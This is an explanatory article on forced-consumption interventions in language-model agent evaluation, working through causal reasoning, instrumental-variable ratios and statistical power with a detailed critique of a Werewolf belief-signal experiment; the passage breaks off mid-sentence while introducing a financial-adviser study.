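# Forced-consumption interventions in agent evaluation: why making a model use a signal can fail as a causal test

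## What is a forced-consumption intervention, and what is it meant to show?

A forced-consumption intervention is an experimental change that instructs or compels an AI agent to use information it could otherwise ignore. Evaluators use it to learn whether the information matters. For example, they may conclude that a forecast is valuable if requiring the agent to use it improves performance, or useless if performance doesn't change, but both conclusions are less reliable than they seem.

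A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop with an environment, such as a game, a website or a code base. At each step, the program assembles a text called the context, which contains the instructions, the history so far and anything else the designers include. The model reads the context, often writes out some reasoning (its chain of thought), and names an action for the program to carry out. A signal is information from outside the agent's own reasoning, such as an estimate of what other players are hiding, a simulator's forecast, a search result, or a sentence that an experimenter has inserted into the chain of thought. A signal has availability if the agent can read it. It has uptake if its content affects how the agent reasons or acts, which availability does not guarantee.

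Suppose an investor pays an adviser but mostly ignores the advice. To find out whether the adviser is any good, her family makes her follow every recommendation for a year. If her returns stay flat, the advice may have been poor, but she may also have followed it only on small sums, or the adviser may have had no strong opinions that year and been guessing. If her returns rise, the family has learned something about the advice, but not whether she understood it or would ever have followed it unprompted.

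The term "forced consumption" comes from Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*. They had language models play Werewolf, a party game of secret roles, with a running estimate of who the werewolves were. In one experimental condition, run over many games, they pressed the agents harder to follow that estimate. The term is not established, but other researchers do much the same thing under other names.

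### Degrees of forcing

The mildest step is only to show the agent the signal. The agent can still ignore it, so this step is the baseline for forcing. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, by Cherep, Ma and colleagues, varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop, and the choices of its shopping agents shifted predictably and substantially. The ordinary belief condition of Gao and colleagues also only shows the signal, with a prompt that presents the estimate as subjective and not as truth. They distinguish "belief availability" from "belief authority", and the remaining steps all add authority.

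An instruction to follow the signal gives the signal more authority but doesn't enforce its use. The stronger Werewolf prompt was an instruction of this kind. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach in its compulsory condition, where the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) included an instruction to simulate an action before taking it. The agent can still ignore such an instruction or follow only its wording, for instance by mentioning the estimate and then voting on other grounds.

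Confidence gating tells the agent to follow the signal only when the margin between the signal's top two choices is large enough. If the signal gives one player a 70% chance of being a werewolf and the next player 15%, the rule applies. If the chances are 40% and 38%, the agent may ignore the signal. Gating therefore mainly changes when the agent is told to follow the signal. Above the threshold, the agent can still disobey the instruction unless code also checks its action.

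When a tool call is compulsory, software handles part of the enforcement. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the usual loop: the application offers the model some tools, the model requests a call, the application runs the code, and a further request returns the output to the model. OpenAI's *Using Tool Required for Customer Service* describes a setting that makes the model call a tool every time, and Albert (2024), in *Tool choice*, documents Anthropic's equivalent, which can also require a specific tool. These settings guarantee only that the model makes the call, since it still fills in the inputs and can ignore the output.

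The current version of Albert's demonstration shows how little forcing a call guarantees. He forces a small Claude model to call a sentiment-scoring tool on a message about someone who had four cats and adopted two more. The model reports a positive score of 0.95, but in the same turn it also calls a calculator on the numbers of cats, which nobody had asked it to do. In the printed outputs for a message about a good meal, the model wrote 159 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning when the call was optional and none when it was compulsory. This compares only one run of each, but it suggests that the setting can affect more than whether the tool is called. Several of Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reject forced calls. One workaround Albert recommends is to name the tool in an explicit instruction, which is a weaker form of forcing.

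An experimenter can also write the signal into the chain of thought, so that the model continues from a sentence as though it had written it. The agent cannot avoid having the sentence in its own text, but it can still argue against it or drop the subject. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that models often ignored or quickly overwrote insertions that fitted badly with the preceding text. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* notes that Claude models from version 4.6 onward no longer let a developer write the opening of the model's reply, so experiments of this type rely on models that evaluators can run themselves.

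In the most extreme version, the experimenter's code discards the agent's choice and carries out whatever the signal recommends, so the agent cannot ignore the signal at that step. This is like the family letting the adviser trade directly instead of giving the investor orders. That can be a good test of the advice, but it doesn't test how the investor uses advice. In a task with many steps, the agent must also continue from an action it did not choose, though it still makes its own later choices.

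### From signal to outcome

Observing means recording what happens when nobody interferes, while intervening means setting something yourself and seeing what follows. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a 2020 DeepMind report by Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, gives an example where the two lead to different conclusions. The researchers trained an agent in a maze where a reward on the left always came with a sand floor and a reward on the right with grass. Without interference, the agent went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left, so it appeared to be seeking the reward. When the researchers set the reward's position independently of the floor, that probability fell to 0.536, close to chance, because the agent had been following the floor.

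In causal notation, the probability measured by watching is P(left | reward on left), and the probability measured by experiment is P(left | do(reward on left)), where "do" means that the experimenter set the value. The agreement rate, the share of decisions in which an agent's action matches the signal's recommendation, is measured by watching. A Werewolf agent may vote for the player ranked first in the estimate only because the same accusation at the table influenced both the vote and the estimate.

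The treatment is what an experimenter sets, and the outcome is what they measure at the end. A mediator carries the treatment's effect to the outcome. For a signal, the chain has five variables, written Z → D → M → A → Y.

| Link | Meaning | The investor | A Werewolf agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, assignment | The condition the experimenter imposes | Her family orders her to follow the advice, or leaves her alone | The prompt demands that the agent follow the estimate, or merely shows it |
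| D, uptake | The signal's content affects reasoning or action | The advice weighs in what she decides | The estimate alters whom the agent suspects or votes for |
| M, reasoning | How the agent arrives at a choice | Her view of the market | Its inferences about who is lying |
| A, action | What the agent does | The order she places | The vote |
| Y, outcome | What the evaluator scores | The year's return | Which side wins |

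A forced-consumption experiment normally reports the difference between the two ends of this chain:

effect of forcing = E[Y | do(Z = forced)] − E[Y | do(Z = not forced)]

Here E[Y] is the average outcome over many games or tasks. If the experimenter assigns the conditions at random, or plays both from the same starting positions, the difference is a sound estimate of the effect of forcing on the outcome, but it contains no information about the links in between. The chain also has a shortcut from D straight to A, because an agent can copy the recommendation into its action without using it in its inferences.

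A second experiment by Déletang and colleagues illustrates the problem with judging agents by outcomes alone. Two agents each had to reach a reward behind a door that was sometimes shut, with a key in the room, and both succeeded in at least 97% of runs. When the researchers set the door's state themselves, one agent fetched the key in 99.8% of runs with the door shut and 51.3% with it open. The other fetched it over 99% of the time either way, so picking up the key was a mediator between door and reward only for the first agent. Because success rates couldn't distinguish the two, the researchers had to work backwards, first intervening on the key and observing the reward, then intervening on the door and observing whether the agent picked up the key.

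In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines describe a continuum of interventions, from hard to soft, based on how much control the experimenter has over the target. A hard intervention makes the target independent of everything else that normally causes it, as when a coin toss decides which patients get a drug. A soft intervention changes the target, but its other causes still affect it. In their example, assigning people an income at random would be hard, while adding $10,000 a year to what they already earn is soft.

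Instructing an agent to use a signal is a hard intervention on the prompt assignment, Z, because the evaluator decides which games get the stricter prompt. It is a soft intervention on uptake, because the agent's role, its private information and the talk at the table still influence the decision. Milder interventions like this leave the agent's reasoning in place but may not change it. Overriding the action is a hard intervention on the action, A, but it bypasses the agent's reasoning and so provides no evidence about it.

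No degree of forcing sets M directly. Eberhardt and Scheines cite an argument by the philosopher John Campbell that nobody can perform a hard intervention on a mental state, because a belief you bring about in a person still depends on what that person believed before. The same practical difficulty applies to language models, whether or not they have mental states, because how an inserted sentence or a strict instruction affects a model depends on the rest of its context.

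### An early case

Forcing can work very well as a causal test, and the same DeepMind report has a clean example, though a dated one, since the agents were small networks trained in grid worlds rather than language models. A red and a blue agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One is the leader and picks its direction at random. The other imitates it within the same time step, except that it acts at random 10% of the time. The task is to identify the leader.

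Watching red and blue cannot show which one leads, because they mostly move together either way. The probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.5 whatever the analyst sees. So the analyst forces red to the left and watches blue. If blue is the leader, its move does not depend on red's, and it goes left half the time. If blue is the imitator, it goes left about nine times in ten. A blue step to the left therefore lowers the probability that blue is the leader to 0.361. A step to the right, which would be rare for an imitator, raises it to 0.823.

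The corridor test is clean because the analysts set red's movement directly, so they didn't have to check whether red complied. They measured a different agent, blue, and wrote down beforehand two hypotheses that predicted different responses. Telling a language-model agent to use a signal is a much weaker test, because the evaluator forces and measures the same agent, and the forcing usually consists of more text for the agent to interpret. Even the corridor test showed only how blue responds to red, not why red moves as it does when left alone.

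### Three questions and two inferences

Forcing an agent to use a signal tends to conflate three questions: whether the agent uses the signal by default, whether using it would help, and whether it works through the agent's reasoning. These questions can easily have different answers. An investor may neglect sound advice or follow bad advice exactly. She may also profit from good advice by copying it onto the order form without reading the argument for it, in which case her own reasoning plays no part in the result.

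Each question needs its own comparison. To measure default use, the evaluator leaves the signal optional and varies or hides it. To measure benefit, the evaluator needs the agent to actually use the signal, which is why forcing is attractive. But a forced arm alone can't measure default use, because forcing overrides the agent's habit. Qian and colleagues separate these two questions by running their simulator in hidden, optional and compulsory modes. The question about reasoning needs evidence on M, which none of those modes provides.

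A forced-consumption intervention that leaves the outcome Y unchanged shows that the signal is useless only if three conditions hold. The forcing must have raised uptake, the signal must have recommended something definite when the agent had to obey it, and the forcing must not have done damage that cancelled out a benefit.

The other inference is that the agent reasons with the signal because forcing changed the outcome. Drawing a conclusion about M from a change in Y requires that Z affect Y only through M. The hard and soft interventions that Eberhardt and Scheines define both act directly on only one variable, but a paragraph of stern instructions may well act on several. It could make an agent more cautious or more talkative, whatever the signal recommends. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility about their unforced result, noting that the mere presence of a belief section in the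 prompt may account for part of the improvement. They had not yet run the arm that would test this, which keeps the section but shuffles its contents.

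## What happened when Werewolf agents were told to follow a belief signal?

In a large experiment published in July 2026, Gao and colleagues found that the players hunting the werewolves won almost twice as often when the agents could see an estimate of who the werewolves were. But the agents' choices seldom matched the estimate's top suspect, so the researchers ran a much smaller experiment in which they pressed the agents to follow the estimate, and the win rate did not rise.

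### The game and the agents

In Werewolf, a small group whose members know one another plays against a larger group that knows almost nothing. Gao and colleagues used a nine-player version with three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter. At night the werewolves choose someone to kill, the seer checks one player's identity, and the witch can save a victim or poison a suspect. During the day the survivors speak in turn and vote to exile one player. The hunter can shoot someone, typically on dying. The six non-werewolves form the good side, which wins by eliminating all three werewolves. The werewolves usually win once they equal the surviving good players in number.

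The same language model played every seat. A separate game engine held the true roles and checked that each action was legal. Before each decision, the software gave the agent only public events, its own private observations and its available actions, so no agent could read another player's role. If a reply was unusable, the engine substituted a safe legal action, which happened in only 28 of 11,724 decisions in the main belief arm. No game failed in any arm. Leaked roles and broken games are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

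The researchers list the model as deepseek-chat, with a temperature (the setting for randomness in a model's output) of 0.6. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), that name pointed to DeepSeek-V3.2 from 1 December 2025 and to V4-Flash from 24 April 2026, so the model behind the results depends on when the games ran. DeepSeek (2026) also announced that the name would stop working on 24 July 2026, so nobody can now repeat the study just by reusing its settings.

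Both versions ran in a non-thinking mode, in which the model answers without first writing a long chain of thought. The game software also removed or rejected any text resembling a chain of thought before it could enter the game. The logs therefore contain speeches, votes and night actions but little private reasoning. In the chain Z → D → M → A → Y, this study measures the prompt, the action and the result well but provides almost no direct evidence about M.

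### How the software estimates who is a werewolf

For each player, the software tracks the probability that each other player is a werewolf, the seer, the witch or another role. It updates these probabilities from a structured list of events, such as claims, votes, deaths and the player's own observations. It doesn't read the full transcript of the discussion or use the true roles.

Three factors determine how far an event moves a probability. The evidence weight, w, reflects how much that type of event counts. The direction, d, reflects whether the event points towards a role or away from it. The source credibility, c, reflects how far the player whose estimate it is trusts the speaker. For an event e, a role r and a speaker s, the software multiplies them:

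Δ = w(e) × d(e, r) × c(s)

It then adds the result to the log-odds of the old probability p to get the new probability p′:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + Δ

The paper describes the factors without giving their values, so the numbers in this example are invented. At the start of a game, Anna, a villager, knows that three of the eight other players are werewolves, so her estimate of the probability that Carl is a werewolf is 3/8, or 0.375. Ben then claims to be the seer and announces that Carl is a werewolf. Suppose such an accusation has weight 1.5 and direction +1, and Anna's estimate gives Ben a credibility of 0.8. The shift is 1.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.2. Carl's log-odds rise from −0.51 to 0.69, a probability of 0.67.

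If Ben's credibility were only 0.2, the shift would be 0.3 and Carl's probability would rise to 0.45. If a second player with the same credibility as Ben made an accusation of the same weight, it would add another 1.2 and raise Carl's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. Working in log-odds lets evidence add up while the probability stays below 1. The example leaves out the rescaling that makes the probabilities of all Carl's possible roles sum to 1. Ben's claim also makes him more likely to be the real seer and more likely to be a werewolf who is bluffing, so the direction of a shift depends on the role as well as the event.

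Gao and colleagues chose the factors by hand. They call the method Bayesian-inspired but don't claim that players given a probability of 0.67 are werewolves 67% of the time. They wanted every change to be traceable to a few named factors. The software can also lock beliefs a player is certain of, such as a werewolf's knowledge of its teammates. Those teammates therefore usually top the werewolf's own list of suspects, which affects several of the results.

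### The effect of showing the estimate

The 1,080 games were split into eight arms. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and the fourth column shows how often the player ranked most likely to be a werewolf actually was one.

| Arm | Games | Good-side win rate | Top suspect was a werewolf | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate removed from the prompt | 200 | 0.205 ± 0.056 | not reported | not reported |
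| Estimate shown to everyone | 200 | 0.390 ± 0.068 | 0.686 | 0.207 |
| Shown to the good side only | 150 | 0.253 ± 0.070 | 0.493 | 0.370 |
| Shown to the werewolves only | 150 | 0.313 ± 0.074 | 0.899 | 0.092 |
| Shown to everyone, simpler update rule | 120 | 0.333 ± 0.084 | 0.668 | 0.201 |
| Shown to everyone, confidence-gated prompt | 80 | 0.412 ± 0.108 | 0.653 | 0.250 |
| Shown to everyone, prompt demanding use | 80 | 0.362 ± 0.105 | 0.688 | 0.280 |
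| Shown to everyone, many games run at once | 100 | 0.300 ± 0.090 | 0.706 | 0.284 |

The main comparison is between the first two rows. Both arms used the same 200 random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, so each game without the estimate was paired with a game that had it. The good side won 41 games without the estimate and 78 with it.

Pairing allows a sharper test than comparing the two totals. In 121 pairs the same side won both games, and those pairs say nothing about which condition is better. In the other 79, the winner changed. If showing the estimate made no difference, about half of those changes should have gone each way. Instead, 58 went in the good side's favour and 21 went against it. McNemar's test turns this imbalance into a single number, here with a small standard correction of 1:

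χ² = (|58 − 21| − 1)² / (58 + 21) = 36² / 79 ≈ 16.4

Chance alone would produce a value this large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Even so, with the estimate, the good side lost 21 of the 41 games it had won without it. The outcome of a single game of Werewolf depends on so many small events that it is a poor measure of how well anyone played.

The test gives good evidence that adding the estimate to this prompt changed the results. It is harder to tell whether the estimate's content was responsible, because the researchers made the baseline by removing the beliefs from a prompt designed around them and leaving the rest of its structure in place. An agent might play worse with this stripped prompt than with one that had never mentioned beliefs, and part of the gain would then come from repairing a damaged prompt. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility and propose a baseline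 written from scratch, but they have not yet run it.

One specific change reported is that witches poisoned fewer good players when they had the estimate. The witch's poison is risky because a wrong guess kills someone on her own side. Without the estimate, witches used it in 29 of 200 games and hit a good player 22 times. With the estimate, they used it in 11 games and hit a good player four times. Each arm had seven correct poisonings, so the drop was entirely in mistaken ones.

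This looks like evidence that the witch used the estimate, since a witch who had merely become more reluctant to poison anyone would probably have made fewer correct poisonings too. But the same pattern would appear if she had acted only when she was already sure, whether or not the estimate helped her. The counts are also small. The difference in accuracy is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the intervals around the two error rates overlap, and Gao and colleagues treat the result as directional. Even if each of the 18 avoided wrong poisonings had saved a game, they would explain only about half of the 37 additional wins.

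### The puzzle of who held the estimate

The results from the two arms with restricted access fit poorly with the natural explanation of the main result, which is that the estimate helps whoever holds it. On this explanation, good players vote better because the estimate helps them work out who the werewolves are.

If the estimate helped whoever saw it, showing it only to the good side should produce most of the gain, perhaps more than showing it to everyone, since the werewolves would get no help. But the good side's win rate in that arm was only 0.253. Showing the estimate only to the werewolves should leave the good side's win rate at or below the baseline of 0.205, but it was 0.313, so the werewolves apparently did worse when only they had the extra information.

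Some of these differences could be noise. If we treat the arms as independent samples, the published figures imply an uncertainty of about ±10 points on the six-point gap between the two restricted arms, so their ranking is uncertain. The gap of about five points between the good-side-only arm and the baseline is also smaller than its uncertainty of roughly ±9. But the werewolves-only arm exceeds the baseline by nearly 11 points, again with an uncertainty of about ±9, and this comparison most directly contradicts the simple account. Gao and colleagues call these arms exploratory and did not correct for making several comparisons.

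They also suggest that the belief section may change how agents behave regardless of its content, or that the two camps may interact asymmetrically. The estimate tells werewolves almost nothing new, because its top suspects are usually their own teammates. Knowing which player is the seer or the witch would be more useful to them, and Gao and colleagues suggest building a version that focuses on this. Seeing its teammates listed as suspects could conceivably make a werewolf more defensive, or more willing to vote against one of them, and either might help the good side. The published averages can't confirm this, and nobody has tested it.

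How to interpret the forcing test depends on where the estimate's benefit came from. If it came from agents acting on the estimate's recommendations, making them obey more closely is a sensible way to increase it. If it came from something else, such as a change in how the werewolves talk, stricter obedience might not increase the benefit and might even undo it.

### What an agreement rate of 0.21 measures

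In the main belief arm, the agents' actions matched the estimate about 21% of the time. Gao and colleagues count a match only when the agent targets the player ranked first. The rate pools both camps and covers only decisions for which the estimate had a recommendation, mainly daytime votes and high-risk role actions.

The overall agreement rate of about one in five looks worse than it is because it pools werewolves with the good side. A werewolf's top suspect is normally a teammate, so following the estimate would mean voting to exile its own side. When it sensibly votes for someone else, that vote is counted as a failure to follow the signal. In the restricted arms, the agreement rate was 0.370 when only the good side had the estimate and 0.092 when only the werewolves had it.

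The same problem affects the estimate's apparent accuracy, because the pooled figures include werewolves' estimates about teammates they already know. In the main belief arm, the top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time, and at least one of the top two was a werewolf 82.5% of the time. In the good-side-only arm, the top suspect was a werewolf 49.3% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a villager guessing at random among eight other players. The estimate gave the good side a useful hint, but a less reliable one than the pooled figures might suggest.

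Gao and colleagues call the agreement rate a lower bound on how much the agents used the estimate. The rate counts only picks of the top suspect, so it would miss an agent that used the estimate to rule out players near the bottom of the list, choose the second name, or speak more cautiously.

The measure can miss some uptake, but calling it a "lower bound" goes too far, because agents can also match the estimate without using it. An agent choosing at random from eight players would match the estimate's top suspect one time in eight, and more often as players die. An agent that followed the discussion would match more often still, since the accusations that persuade it also feed the estimate. The software can calculate estimates without showing them to anyone, so the researchers could easily measure this accidental agreement by counting how often agents in the baseline arm matched an estimate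 they had never seen. The results don't include this figure, so how much of the 21% reflects uptake remains unknown.

### The forcing test

The agents followed the estimate only a fifth of the time. If it contained useful information, a stricter prompt might help them benefit more from it. Gao and colleagues tested this with two more arms of 80 games each, again pairing the games by seed.

The comparison arm used a confidence-gated prompt, while the forced arm's prompt told agents more forcefully to follow the top recommendation. In both arms, everyone could see the estimate, and the model produced the final action. The software recorded whether each action matched the recommendation but did not replace actions that differed.

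The agreement rate rose from 0.250 to 0.280, or about three more matches per hundred decisions. The good side's win rate fell from 0.412 to 0.362, or from 33 wins to 29. Because the intervals extend about 11 points either side of each win rate, Gao and colleagues do not claim that forcing did any harm. They conclude that the stricter prompt gave no reliable improvement. An experiment of this size could have detected only a large difference in win rate.

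Agents in the gated arm could already read the estimate, and their instructions told them to follow it when it was clear. The test therefore compares a conditional instruction with a more demanding one, so it can't show how much agents gain from using the signal at all. A null result here is compatible with the estimate being very valuable, because the gated prompt may already have secured most of the available benefit and left little for a stricter version to add.

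Another arm raises doubts about whether the stricter prompt changed the agents' behaviour at all. Gao and colleagues repeated the ordinary belief condition with a concurrency setting of 32 instead of 4, to check whether heavy load on the model's servers was distorting the results. Server trouble could hurt one side more, because a witch may lose her turn when a request fails, while the werewolves can still rely on one another's nominations. No requests failed. The agreement rate in this arm was 0.284, slightly higher than in the arm with the stricter prompt, even though agents here were not required to follow the belief signal.

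The rate in the original version of the same condition was 0.207, so two runs of one prompt differed by almost eight points, more than twice the rise that Gao and colleagues observed under forcing. The seeds may explain some of this difference, and the paired design of the forcing test should remove part of that variation. Still, a three-point rise is weak evidence that the instruction affected the agents' decisions. In the earlier chain, the researchers changed Z, the prompt, but may have barely changed D, the uptake.

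### How Gao and colleagues explain it

Their explanation is that the estimate is often flat when the agent has to decide, leaving no clear recommendation to enforce. They argue that a strict instruction would then seldom take effect if it applied only above a confidence threshold. Applying it regardless would make the agent treat a near-tie as a firm accusation, which in their words risks "turning uncertainty into artificial confidence".

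Some of their figures fit this reading. They measure separation, the average werewolf probability that the estimate gives to real werewolves minus the average it gives to everyone else. Separation was 0.356 in the main belief arm, but that again includes werewolves who know their teammates. In the good-side-only arm it was 0.043, so the estimate gave real werewolves an average probability only about four percentage points higher than innocent players. Gao and colleagues point out that this need not be a defect in the estimate. When the public evidence doesn't distinguish the two sides, the estimate should give both similar probabilities, and a more decisive estimate would be less reliable.

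They therefore advise designers to make the estimate available and let its confidence determine how much influence it has. Evaluators should also consider that confidence when an agent departs from the estimate. A departure can be harmful, as when a good player ignores a strong suspect for no clear reason. It can be justified, as when the estimate is flat and the agent has noticed something in the conversation that the estimate doesn't reflect. It can also be strategic, as when a werewolf votes against a teammate to look innocent. When the estimate is flat, a departure is weak evidence of a mistake, so counting every departure as an error would penalize agents for reasonable doubt.

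In the body of the paper, Gao and colleagues call this explanation plausible and say that their data support it but do not establish it. The heading above the result makes a stronger claim, that forced consumption "fails when belief is flat". To show that, they would need to compare forced and unforced votes separately for sharp and flat estimates, and the published results give only averages for each arm. Flatness may well be the reason, but the figures would be the same if the agents had mostly disregarded the instruction.

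They also acknowledge that they tested only one model and that others may respond differently to the same estimate. Their hand-written rules can miss subtle language and long-running deception that an experienced player would notice. They have not yet counted how many departures from the estimate fall into each class of their classification scheme, or measured the good side's accuracy separately at the moment of voting. They caution that Werewolf is simpler and more controlled than real settings with hidden information, such as fraud detection or negotiation.

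The limitation the researchers consider most important applies to the main result, not the forcing test. Without the shuffled-belief arm, they cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of its presence in the prompt. They plan to run that arm and the baseline written from scratch, then repeat both on a second model. For now, they attribute the higher win rate to the belief condition as a whole and leave the mechanism unresolved.

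## Why does a forced arm with no gain say so little about the signal?

The strict prompt didn't raise the win rate in the Werewolf test, but this could have happened even if the belief estimate was very useful. The prompt barely changed what the agents did, 80 games per arm are enough to detect only very large effects, and real changes in play may not show up in the win rate.

### When the instruction changes little

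Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a drug, because they can assign patients to it at random but can't make them all take it. Comparing the patients who took the drug with those who didn't would be unfair, since people who take their pills reliably may also eat better or see a doctor sooner. Researchers therefore often use intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the alternative, regardless of what they took. This comparison is fair because assignment was random, but it measures the effect of being assigned to the drug, which may be much smaller than the effect of taking it.

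In an encouragement design, researchers urge a randomly chosen group to do something that everyone is free to do, such as getting a flu vaccination, and then compare that group with the people they didn't urge. The Werewolf test was effectively an encouragement design, since agents in both arms could read the estimate and only their instructions differed.

Suppose that an instruction affects the outcome only by changing uptake, and that each extra use of the signal is worth the same amount. Then:

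effect of the instruction = change in uptake × effect of full uptake

Full uptake means going from never following the signal to always following it. Suppose following the adviser on every trade, instead of none, would raise the investor's annual return by four percentage points. If her family's order moves her from following 20% of the recommendations to following 70%, her return rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. If the order moves her only from 20% to 23%, the advice is just as good, but her return rises by 0.12 points, too little to notice in one year's results.

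In the Werewolf test, the agreement rate rose from 0.250 to 0.280. Suppose full uptake of the estimate would raise the good side's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. A three-point rise in uptake would then add only 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 points to the win rate, or about one extra win in 80 games. A flat result was therefore likely however good the estimate was.

### The instrumental-variable ratio

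Researchers can rearrange the same formula to estimate the effect of uptake from an experiment in which compliance was poor. They divide the change in the outcome by the change in uptake:

effect of uptake = (E[Y | forced] − E[Y | not forced]) / (E[D | forced] − E[D | not forced])

This is the instrumental-variable ratio. The assigned condition, Z, is the instrument. The experimenter controls it, and it causes uptake to vary. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) sets out the assumptions that give the ratio a causal meaning. Its main example uses the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate how military service affected later mortality. A low lottery number made a man more likely to serve but didn't guarantee it.

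| Assumption | What it requires | The Werewolf test |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Nothing about the units influences which condition they get | Reasonable, since the researchers played both prompts from the same seeds |
| No interference | One unit's condition doesn't affect another unit's outcome | Plausible between games, but false between players in the same game |
| Exclusion | The instruction affects the outcome only through uptake | Doubtful, since sterner wording may change other behaviour too |
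| Relevance | The instruction changes average uptake | A rise of 0.030, if it is real |
| Monotonicity | The instruction doesn't make any unit use the signal less | Unknown, since some agents may react against a stricter prompt |

Even when all five hold, the ratio applies only to the units whose behaviour the instruction changed. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin call these compliers, and distinguish them from always-takers, who take the treatment in either condition, and never-takers, who take it in neither.

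If we treat each Werewolf decision as a unit and each match as uptake, about 25 decisions in 100 were always-takers, 72 were never-takers and three were compliers. The experiment provides no evidence about how much the estimate would have helped in the 72 never-takers, where a useful but neglected signal would help most. The three compliers may also be unusual, because an agent that changes its vote in response to a slightly firmer prompt may have had no strong view to begin with.

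The published averages give this ratio:

(0.362 − 0.412) / (0.280 − 0.250) = −0.050 / 0.030 ≈ −1.67

Taken literally, full uptake would lower the good side's chance of winning by 167 percentage points, which is impossible. The calculation is only an illustration, because it divides a change in the win rate per game by a change in the uptake rate per decision, and the decisions come from both camps. A proper version would need uptake measured for each game. Even so, this calculation shows that forcing changed uptake far too little to divide by safely.

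Economists call an instrument like this weak. If the true rise in agreement were six points instead of three, the ratio would be −0.83, and if it were one point, the ratio would be −5. If agreement had really fallen by one point, the ratio would be +5, and the estimate would seem extremely helpful. Dividing by 0.03 also multiplies every other error by about 33. If the strict wording lowered the good side's win rate by one point for a reason unrelated to the estimate, the ratio would shift by 0.33.

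Gao and colleagues give no confidence interval for the agreement rates, but a rough calculation suggests how uncertain the rise is. Suppose each game had 20 decisions that counted towards the rate, or 1,600 per arm, and all were independent. The 95% interval for the three-point rise would then run from about zero to six points. Economists often check the strength of an instrument with the F statistic, which in this simple case is the squared ratio of the rise to its standard error. By a common rule of thumb, F should be at least 10, and here it would be about 3.7. Votes in the same game depend on the same speeches, so the decisions are not independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

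### Two runs of the same prompt

The rise also looks small compared with the gap between the main active-belief arm and its high-concurrency replica. Both used the same prompt, but their agreement rates were 0.207 and 0.284. If the 20 decisions in each game were independent, that gap would be more than six standard errors, and chance would almost never produce it. Either decisions within a game are strongly correlated, which makes all the agreement rates less precise than they look, or something other than the prompt differed between the two runs.

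Different seeds are one possible cause of the gap. The main arm used seeds 7000 to 7199, but the paper doesn't state which seeds the replica used. The replica had only 100 games, so it shared at most half of the main arm's seeds. If some are shared, Gao and colleagues could compare those games to see how much agreement varies when the starting conditions are the same. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from seeds, server load or drift in the model behind the service.

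The win rates also differ, at 0.390 in the main arm and 0.300 in the replica. The same calculation gives −0.090 / 0.077 ≈ −1.17. This ratio has the same sign as the one in the forcing test and is nearly as large, even though nobody had told the replica's agents to follow the estimate more closely. An evaluator who mistook the replica for a forced arm could have concluded that following the estimate greatly reduced the win rate.

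### What 80 games per arm can detect

The first step in judging the win rates is to calculate the uncertainty of the difference between them. Treating the two arms as unpaired, the standard error is:

√(0.412 × 0.588 / 80 + 0.362 × 0.638 / 80) ≈ 0.077

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 points, either side of the observed five-point drop, from about −20 to +10 points. The strict prompt could therefore have lowered the good side's chances by as much as 20 points or raised them by as much as 10. A 10-point gain would be more than half the 18.5-point rise between the arm without the estimate and the arm that showed it to everyone.

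Gao and colleagues describe the five-point drop as well within an interval of ±11 points. But ±11 is the uncertainty of one arm's win rate, and the difference between two arms' rates is more uncertain than either rate alone. Combining the published intervals gives about ±15 points for the difference (√(10.8² + 10.5²)). Their conclusion that the drop is not reliable still stands, but they can't rule out as many effects as ±11 suggests.

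A test's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. To detect a true drop from 0.412 to 0.362, they would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.412 × 0.588 + 0.362 × 0.638) / 0.050² ≈ 1,480 games per arm

The forcing test had 80 games per arm. It had about a one in ten chance of detecting a real five-point drop, and it needed a difference of about 22 points to reach 80% power. An unpaired test of this size would miss even an effect as large as the main result, a rise from 0.205 to 0.390, about one time in four. Detecting the hypothetical 1.5-point gain from an extraordinarily valuable estimate would take around 17,000 games per arm, while the entire study had 1,080 games.

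Pairing can reduce these numbers because it removes luck that both games in a pair share. A deal of roles that favours the werewolves should hurt the good side under either prompt, so the disadvantage cancels when the researchers compare the two games. The size of the reduction depends on how often shared luck makes paired games end the same way.

The results of the forcing test don't include the number of pairs in which the winner changed, but the larger comparison of games with and without the estimate gives some indication. The good side won both games in 20 of the 200 pairs, compared with about 16 expected if the seeds had made no difference. The correlation between paired outcomes was therefore only about 0.10, so pairing would reduce the requirement from 1,480 games per arm to a little over 1,330.

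The seed probably matters so little because it fixes only the starting conditions. The model's replies still vary at random, so two games with the same seed can differ from the first speech onward. If the correlation were 0.5, pairing would halve the number of games needed, but whole games of Werewolf diverge too quickly for the correlation to be that high.

### When the score misses the change

More games would not help if the outcome measure did not capture what the signal changed. In *AgentDrift*, a study of AI financial advisers, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen even when uptake is strong. They replayed 23-turn advisory conversations with ten users. At every turn, the agent could look up market data, news and the user's profile before recommending a ranked shortlist from ten stocks. Each stock had a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative), and each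 user had a limit based on how much risk they said they would accept.

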